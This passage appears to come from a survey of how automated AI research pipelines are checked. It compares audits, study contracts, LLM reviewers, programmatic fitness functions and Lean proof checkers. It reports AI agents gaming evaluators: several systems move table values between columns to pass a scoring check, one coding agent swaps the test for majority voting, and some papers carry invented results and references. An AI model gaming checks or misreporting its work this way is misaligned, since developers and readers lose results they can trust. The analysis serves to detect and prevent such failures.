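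The audit missed at least one violation. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster, and the scoring program checked the number of rows and characters but not whether each value was still in the right column. Three systems, including ScientistOne, exploited this by moving values between columns. Five model judges decided whether each paper had broken the rules, and only one of them flagged ScientistOne's, so the paper counted as clean. Meng and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, and they acknowledge that they did not estimate how many failures the audit misses.

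The checks also take time and computing power. The auditors had to rerun each solution, look up every reference in several databases, collect repeated votes from model judges and confirm most of the flagged problems by hand. Rerunning works best when a fixed program does the scoring. On one of the five tasks, the score depended partly on the speed of the hardware, so the auditors could not check that score.

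That fixed program matters because rerunning an agent's own code proves very little if the agent invented the data. Rerunning the DU-VPT code would have produced much the same fake results.

### Agreeing on the study before the results are in

A chain of evidence covers what is in the paper, but it is less useful for noticing what the agent left out, such as four failed runs. To notice those, a reviewer needs to know how many runs there should have been.

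In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose that a pipeline commit to a study contract before it runs anything. The contract records the question, the data, the methods to compare, the metrics, all planned runs and the broadest claim the results could support. It also lists the changes the agent may make along the way. A person approves the contract, and the agent cannot edit it afterwards. The idea resembles the registered reports that some journals use, but a program can check much of the contract.

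For the dropout paper, the contract might list two methods with ten random seeds each, for a total of 20 runs. If only 16 finish, the record must still account for all 20. If the contract covers only small language models, the agent cannot make claims about large ones.

Waks and Glocker explain why more careful reading is not enough. Two studies could have identical files that lack a particular result, when only one study's contract required it. That study has broken its contract and the other has not, but a reviewer who sees only the files has to give both the same verdict.

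One test used eight small study packages, each with a correct version and a version containing a planted fault. A program with access to the contracts caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen language models that did not see the contracts flagged a defect in 104 of 144 cases and mostly abstained in the rest. Six of the faults created a contradiction in the files, such as a claim about external data backed only by internal data, and each of these was caught by 16 to 18 models. Only two models noticed that the rules for splitting the data were missing, and only one noticed a missing results file.

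This pattern fits the argument, but the test can't prove it. Waks and Glocker wrote the packages themselves, and the program had both the contract and the specific rule for the fault it was checking for. They caution against treating the result as a fair comparison between programs and language models. The pattern suggests that LLM reviewers are reasonably good at finding contradictions, and that developers should worry more about omissions.

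A person has to read and approve each contract, so a pipeline that produces a paper every few hours would soon have a queue of contracts waiting. A strict contract could also stop an agent from following up a surprising result, although Waks and Glocker allow amendments and exploratory work with weaker claims. A pipeline rewarded for fulfilling its contracts might also learn to propose trivial studies that it can't fail to complete.

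### Using limited checking time well

Nobody can audit hundreds of papers a week by hand. You and colleagues, whose model of authors' effort appeared earlier, argue that AI reviewers should therefore spend their time on verification and stop imitating human reviews. They recommend four kinds of check:

- a map that links each main claim to the evidence for it
- quick tests of the code for common mistakes, such as test data leaking into training
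- repeated runs with different random seeds
- stress tests that try the method under conditions the authors did not choose

They support the recommendation with a formula. Suppose a venue receives claims at rate R, a decisive check of one claim costs C, and the venue has capacity B for such checks. It can then check a fraction q = B/(RC) of the claims, or all of them if that comes to more than 1. If r is the variance of the errors in an unchecked score divided by the variance of the papers' true value, the correlation between score and true value is

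ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

For example, if a pipeline writes 100 papers a week and its developer can check 25, q is 0.25. If r = 2, checking raises the correlation from 0.58 to 0.69. The formula slightly overestimates the correlation because it treats every score as a blend of checked and unchecked judgement, whereas You and colleagues describe a venue that checks some papers fully and others not at all. In that case, (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlation is 0.63.

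Either way, checking a quarter of the papers helps only a little. The model also assumes that a check reveals a paper's true value, which is far more than any of the audits in this section can do. You and colleagues offer an argument and a model, and no experiment shows that venues using these checks would make better decisions.

Computing cost is the main practical obstacle to repeating experiments. Ten more runs of a small dropout experiment are cheap, but ten more runs of a large training job may cost more than the rest of the project. You et al. suggest that venues check a random sample of accepted papers, so that authors can't count on a weak result going unnoticed. This could deter people, but a pipeline has no reputation to protect, so an audit will change its behaviour only if the developer uses the outcome to fix the system or to decide which papers to keep.

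### Making an integrity flag count

These checks matter little if a paper can fail them and still get a good score, as flagged papers often did in the BadScientist experiments. The simplest remedy is a rule that papers with certain flags are rejected, regardless of the rest of the review.

ResearchArena's artifact-aware review told reviewers to automatically reject papers with invented references or numbers that differ from the results file, which meant a score of 4 or lower. The reviewers did not apply this rule reliably. Kimi Code gave its own system's papers an average score of 5.0, although the human auditors found fake or faulty references in 72% of them. The compiler paper that claimed 87 benchmarks instead of 20 averaged 5.3, one of the better scores in the study, so at least one of its three reviewers must have given it a 6 or more. These reviewers had full access to the files, so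 either they did not check them closely enough or they did not treat what they found as decisive.

An instruction in a prompt is evidently a weak way to enforce a rule. Waks and Glocker distinguish between raising an objection, deciding that a claim is unsupported, and refusing to release the paper. A developer could have language models raise the objections and an ordinary program block the release. Zhang and colleagues did not compare reviews with and without the rule, so their study doesn't show how much difference stricter enforcement would make.

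Automatic rejection would also exclude honest papers whenever a flag is wrong. The detector that Luo and colleagues tested had false alarm rates of 22% to 42% for the four faults. If its mistakes were independent, a project with none of the faults would have about a 77% chance of at least one flag. Such flags are useful for deciding which papers a person should read, but they should not be enough to reject a paper. A reference that no database contains, or a number that differs from the results file, is a much safer reason for rejection.

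Once a flag can get a paper rejected, a pipeline that selects its papers by outcome will favour whatever avoids the flag. That could mean reporting honestly, or changing the results file to match the text. The record of each run therefore has to be stored where the agent can't write to it. Waks and Glocker assume that it is, and their program can't detect a false record if that assumption is wrong.

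### Faithful reports of bad experiments

All of these remedies would let some worthless experiments through. Jr. AI Scientist produced an example when it tried to improve a method for telling familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. Programs in this field usually process the familiar test images in some batches and the unfamiliar ones in others. The agent's method adjusted each image's score using statistics from its batch. Since every batch contained only familiar or only unfamiliar images, those statistics gave the method information about the right answer, and the improvement in its results was spurious.

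An audit would find nothing wrong with an accurate paper about this experiment. The code runs, the score reproduces, the references exist and the method section matches the program. A study contract might not prevent the mistake either, because the data and metric are the ones the agent had said it would use. Miyai and colleagues write that an expert would recognise the problem immediately. They found that the agent often produced invalid solutions of this kind during its many attempts to raise the score, and they expect the problem to persist as coding agents improve.

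A stress test with mixed batches would have exposed the error, but only if someone had thought to run it. In the arithmetic paper at the ICLR workshop, nearly every test question had also appeared in training. Rerunning that code would have reproduced the reported accuracy without revealing the overlap, so someone would have had to think of comparing the test questions with the training data.

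## How a learned judge differs from a programmatic fitness function

Some automated research doesn't need a reviewer. When the goal is a faster program or a larger graph, a developer can write a programmatic fitness function, a fixed program that runs or checks each candidate and returns a score. These functions also produce errors, but of a different kind, and people can often fix those errors in a way they can't fix a language model's judgment.

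### How AlphaEvolve searches

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs through repeated small edits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the system using the puzzle of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a loop of four lines. The best answer has 175 lines.

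1. A researcher writes an evaluator, here a short function that checks a graph for triangles and four-line loops and counts its lines. The researcher also supplies a simple starting program that draws some valid graph, and marks which parts of the code the system may change.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
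3. A language model proposes edits, each of which names a piece of code to find and a piece to replace it with.
4. Ordinary software applies the edits and runs the new program. The evaluator scores the graph that comes out.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, and later rounds build on them.

The evaluator runs the code and ignores what the model wrote about it, so the score would not change if the model claimed 180 lines in a code comment. Researchers can also order the tests from easiest to hardest, so that a bad candidate fails a test that takes little compute before it reaches one that takes a lot.

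For hard problems, Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve evolve a program that searches for a graph. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best graph it finds. One slow call to a language model can then lead to a search through millions of graphs.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, worked on the same principle but evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of model samples, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

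Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Anyone can check these results without trusting the model, for example by counting the multiplications and confirming that the product is correct.

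### The two evaluators compared

| | Programmatic fitness function | LLM reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The candidate itself | A description of it, in manuscript-only review |
| Effect of wording | None, if the candidate cannot alter the evaluation | Can move the score with the research unchanged |
| Repeatability | Exact for a count or a proof, noisy for a timing | Scores often differ between two reviews of one paper |
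| Cost per call | From almost nothing to about 100 hours of computing | Often a dollar or so, and a few minutes |
| Form of its errors | Accurate answers to a wrong or incomplete question | Many small preferences that nobody has listed |
| What it can judge | Only what somebody has defined in code | Almost anything a paper discusses, including novelty and importance |

A programmatic fitness function can cost more to run than a learned judge. Checking a 50-point graph takes almost no computation, but Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 computing hours on one candidate if the evaluator has to train a model or run a long search. A developer with a small budget may be tempted to replace such a test with a model's opinion of the method, which saves money but leaves the method's performance unmeasured.

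Artifact-aware review reduces the difference in the first row but doesn't eliminate it, because a language model still has to interpret the files.

The difference in the last row is the main reason LLM reviewers exist. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach excludes research that needs manual experiments. A program can score whether a question was worth asking, or whether an explanation is illuminating, only if somebody first turns those qualities into something it can calculate.

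### A faster algorithm, timed and reviewed

Suppose a pipeline writes a new sorting routine and a paper claiming the routine is 30% faster than the standard one. The pipeline timed each routine once and ran the standard one first, while the computer was still loading the data, so the comparison was unfair.

A timing harness is a program that runs a new sorting routine and the standard one under the same conditions. It gives both the same lists, checks that the output is correctly sorted, and times 25 runs of each. If the standard routine averages 100 milliseconds and the new one 96, the measured improvement is 4%, regardless of how well the paper's introduction is written.

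The table given to the LLM reviewer lists 30%, and the reviewer cannot tell from the manuscript that the true figure is 4%. A good review might include a question about how often the pipeline repeated the measurement, which would help if the pipeline responded with more runs. The reviewer can also raise points that the harness cannot. For example, it might cite an older routine that uses the same trick, or point out that all the test lists were in random order although real data is often nearly sorted.

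Chance can also distort the harness's scores. Suppose a search produces 1,000 variants that all take 100 milliseconds, and a single timing varies with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. The fastest of the 1,000 timings will be about 90 milliseconds, so the search will appear to have found a 10% improvement. The same selection effect inflates the best of many review scores. The developer can remove the false improvement simply by timing the winner again, whereas a second review would still have the reviewer's bias.

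A more serious problem arises if the harness uses the same lists in every run. A variant could store its answers in the first run and return them instantly in the other 24. Its output would be correct and its average time very short, but it would be no better at sorting a new list. A search over thousands of variants may well find this trick. Once somebody notices, the developer can generate new lists for every run and keep the cheating routine as a permanent test case that the harness must reject.

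The correctness check comes before the speed ranking. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on code for computing on encrypted data, describes a loop in which only correct, high-ranking programs return to the database.

### A gap that the search found

Lange and colleagues documented a case of this kind in The Agentic Scientist, Sakana AI's pipeline from October 2026. They asked it to improve the training of a small language model that solves math problems. An evaluator measured the share of problems the trained model solved in a single attempt.

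One of the coding agents also changed the test in two of its three runs. It let the model answer each problem several times and counted the most common answer, which raises accuracy even if the training has not improved. The agent was instructed to develop a better training algorithm but was never told to keep the test the same. Neither the evaluator nor the pipeline's LLM-checked rubrics flagged the change. The researchers found it when they audited the programs by hand and excluded the affected results.

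Keeping the test code where the agent cannot edit it fixes the problem. Finding the problem was harder, and it took a person who knew what the task was meant to measure.

### Repairing a proof checker

Programs that check mathematical proofs are probably the most reliable fitness functions in research, but even they have had exploitable bugs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians, and a component called the kernel makes the final decision to accept or reject each proof.

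In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The proof was invalid and relied on a missing check in the kernel, as Lean's creator explains in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

Three days later, another user reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later, and they added the exploit to a public set of tests for proof checkers. A learned judge has no comparable fix. Even directly instructing LLM reviewers not to reward presentation did not make them less sensitive to style.

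A second, independent checker called Nanoda had also accepted the false proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. But the version of Nanoda that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. De Moura also reports that a later search with an OpenAI security model found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which Nanoda caught. Two checkers therefore seem considerably safer than one, provided both are up to date.

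By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one whose checking method has been mathematically proved consistent, assuming that set theory is consistent. It can check Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds. The software that compiles and runs it could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in another programming language.

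Even a tiny bug in a proof checker can matter if the problem is hard enough. Suppose each attempt has probability g of producing a real proof and probability b of producing a false one that exploits the bug. The share of accepted proofs that are false is then b/(b + g), however many attempts there are. If b is one in 100,000 and g is one in 1,000, about 1% of accepted proofs are false. If g is only one in 10 million, the share is 99%. A second checker is therefore most worth using when the first accepts a proof of a famous conjecture that has resisted every earlier attempt.

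### Where the contrast weakens

The Collatz case supports the idea that people can describe a gap in a program, test for it and close it. This was easy because the failure was beyond dispute, the faulty code was short, and everyone agreed on what the kernel should have done.

A programmatic fitness function works less well when nobody can fully state what it should measure. Georgiev and colleagues found that setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took no more than a few hours, but they call the choice of verifier critical. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. Developers can fix a gap in the scoring program once they find it, but they have no way to list the gaps that remain.

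The difference between a learned judge and a programmatic fitness function also narrows when the function is a benchmark. If a pipeline tries hundreds of methods on the same 500 test questions, the winner will be partly suited to those questions, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. Fresh questions will expose the problem, but a search that keeps using them will soon fit them too.

Some learned judges have errors that people can describe and reduce. A strict length limit removes much of the benefit of padding, and a developer can test a reviewer with confident and cautious versions of the same paper. But the developer can't be sure that a repair is complete. Changing the prompt or retraining the model may alter its behaviour on every other paper, so the developer has to validate it again from scratch. A corrected programmatic fitness function can also be wrong in new ways, but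 its developer can read the change and rerun the old tests.

### 722 manuscripts

A proof covers every case, not just those somebody tried in a benchmark run. Georgiev and colleagues combined benchmark runs with proof on a problem about finite versions of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a promising general construction, the reasoning system Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean code.

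Translating proofs into Lean used to be very slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

A month later, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, only some of which had gone through such a check. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean.

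OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. Xena confirms that none of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements of results.

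The three papers that failed all lacked Lean code, but they failed because of the same error, so they should count as one failure. An error in a paper chosen at random would have had a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code, which makes this weak evidence that Lean helps. A better reason to think so is that Lean checks each step of a proof, so a proof that depends on a wrong sign should not compile. An LLM reviewer might catch the same error, or might miss it in an otherwise convincing paper.

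Checked proofs also avoid the inflated score that usually comes from picking the best of many attempts. A proof that passes the checker is just as valid if it was the only success in 4,000 attempts, unless it passed because of a bug in the checker.

### What a proof checker leaves to readers

A valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code looks right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as meaningful. Someone who knows Lean would notice the error quickly.

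Longer statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on that list.

The Lean code may also prove less than the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena finds around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

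Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, note that a model translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper can't rely on it as a check of the written argument.

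Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. This suggests that no program will ever certify every translation, and that people or learned judges will have to assess some of them. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't mean that translating an ordinary paper usually fails.

Readers also need to compile the code, which is not always practical. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make claims about the work until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

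A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem matters. The day after OpenAI's release, a group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody in their field had asked for this work, and called publishing more than 700 documents at once a display of power. Others may find the same results very useful. A proof that compiles supports neither side, because they disagree about what mathematics is for.

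Whether a paper gives proper credit is a separate question. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covers an earlier dispute, from August, over whether OpenAI had followed academic norms. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Lean could support OpenAI on correctness, but whether it met those standards depends on matters such as how a paper treats earlier work, which only someone who knows the literature can judge.

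### When the two scores agree

Most machine learning research has no equivalent of a proof checker, but researchers can compare review scores with benchmark results. Lange and colleagues ran The Agentic Scientist on five tasks with 14 combinations of language model and agent software. Each of the 70 runs produced a program with measured performance and a paper about it. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer then scored the papers.

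Better performance correlated with higher review scores on four of the five tasks. The correlation was strongest for hyperparameter optimization, where the pipeline designed a method for choosing a program's settings. It was almost absent for learned optimization, where the pipeline designed a network that trains other networks. Lange and colleagues ranked both measures within each task and found an overall correlation of 0.44.

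The correlation of 0.44 between program performance and review rank is encouraging, because a reviewer that responded only to style would not directly favour the better programs. But the correlation is moderate, and differences in performance account for only about 19% of the variation in review ranks. Stronger language models may also have produced both better programs and better-written papers, which would make the two scores rise together even if the reviewer ignored the results. A fairer test would have one model write up strong and weak programs in the same style.

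Lange and colleagues warn that a pipeline can overfit review scores "like any other metric", and they found signs of the same problem in their benchmark scores. In the mathematics training experiment, some programs used settings so aggressive that training occasionally collapsed when the researchers repeated it. But most of the improvement was real. The best accuracy rose from about 53% to 72% on the problems used for the search, and from 48% to 68% on a test set the pipeline had never used.

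A method can also raise its benchmark score while doing worse on another measure. In one task, a method for making a language model's internal signals easier to interpret reduced reconstruction error but did worse on a second measure. In another, a method for predicting from tables raised balanced accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy. The gains in mathematics training came from combining known techniques, so they showed good engineering more than a new idea. A reviewer that read the full results and knew the literature could notice all of this, but the search score could not reflect it.

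### Combining a program with a judge

Each kind of evaluator can do something the other can't, so many developers use both. ScientistTwo, for instance, requires a method to beat a benchmark before a reviewer sees the paper. AlphaEvolve lets users add a language model's grades for qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as how simple a solution is. These grades can count towards the total score or disqualify candidates that fall short.

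Correctness, like the most reliable integrity flags, works better as a pass/fail requirement than as one part of a total score, where a wrong paper can still score well by being impressive. It therefore makes sense for a program to decide which candidates are correct and for a judge to rank the correct ones by significance.

A gate does not make the ranking more reliable. Suppose the scores in the earlier example of 100 papers are half significance and half error, and 30 papers pass the gate. If correctness and significance are unrelated, the highest-scoring of the 30 has an expected score of 2.89 and an expected significance of 1.44, compared with 3.55 and 1.77 without the gate. The developer gives up some significance for a correct result, but half of the winner's lead still comes from the judge's error.

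The gate prevents a pipeline from gaining by inventing results, but the pipeline can still exploit whatever the gate doesn't check, such as by making a small correct result sound important. In mathematics, it could pass the gate with a modest corollary and then show the judge an abstract about a famous conjecture. Developers can prevent this particular trick by having the judge rank the formal statement that passed, with the paper only as background.

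A learned judge can also supplement a programmatic fitness function by guiding the search. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when scores improve gradually and sometimes struggles when they do not. A proof checker gives almost no guidance, because nearly complete proofs and hopeless ones both fail. A language model could estimate which failed attempts are promising. Its mistakes would waste computing time, but a proof would still have to pass the checker to be accepted.

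A programmatic gate also influences which problems get worked on. A pipeline that has to pass one will do better on questions that already have a test, and a developer who rewards passes will get more work on those questions. These still cover a wide range of fields. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) mentions uses from physics to electricity grids. But a question that takes months to turn into a test, or that needs a new kind of measurement, will seem less worth pursuing.

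The developer also has to decide who writes the programmatic fitness function. The Agentic Scientist can draft its own tasks from a short description, including the programs that score the candidates. Ordinary software checks that these programs run, and a language model judges whether they are faithful to the research goal. The resulting fitness function is only as trustworthy as that model's judgement. Lange and colleagues report that the drafting works for simple tasks, such as packing circles into a space, but can fail on larger ones. They prepared the five tasks in their comparison by hand.
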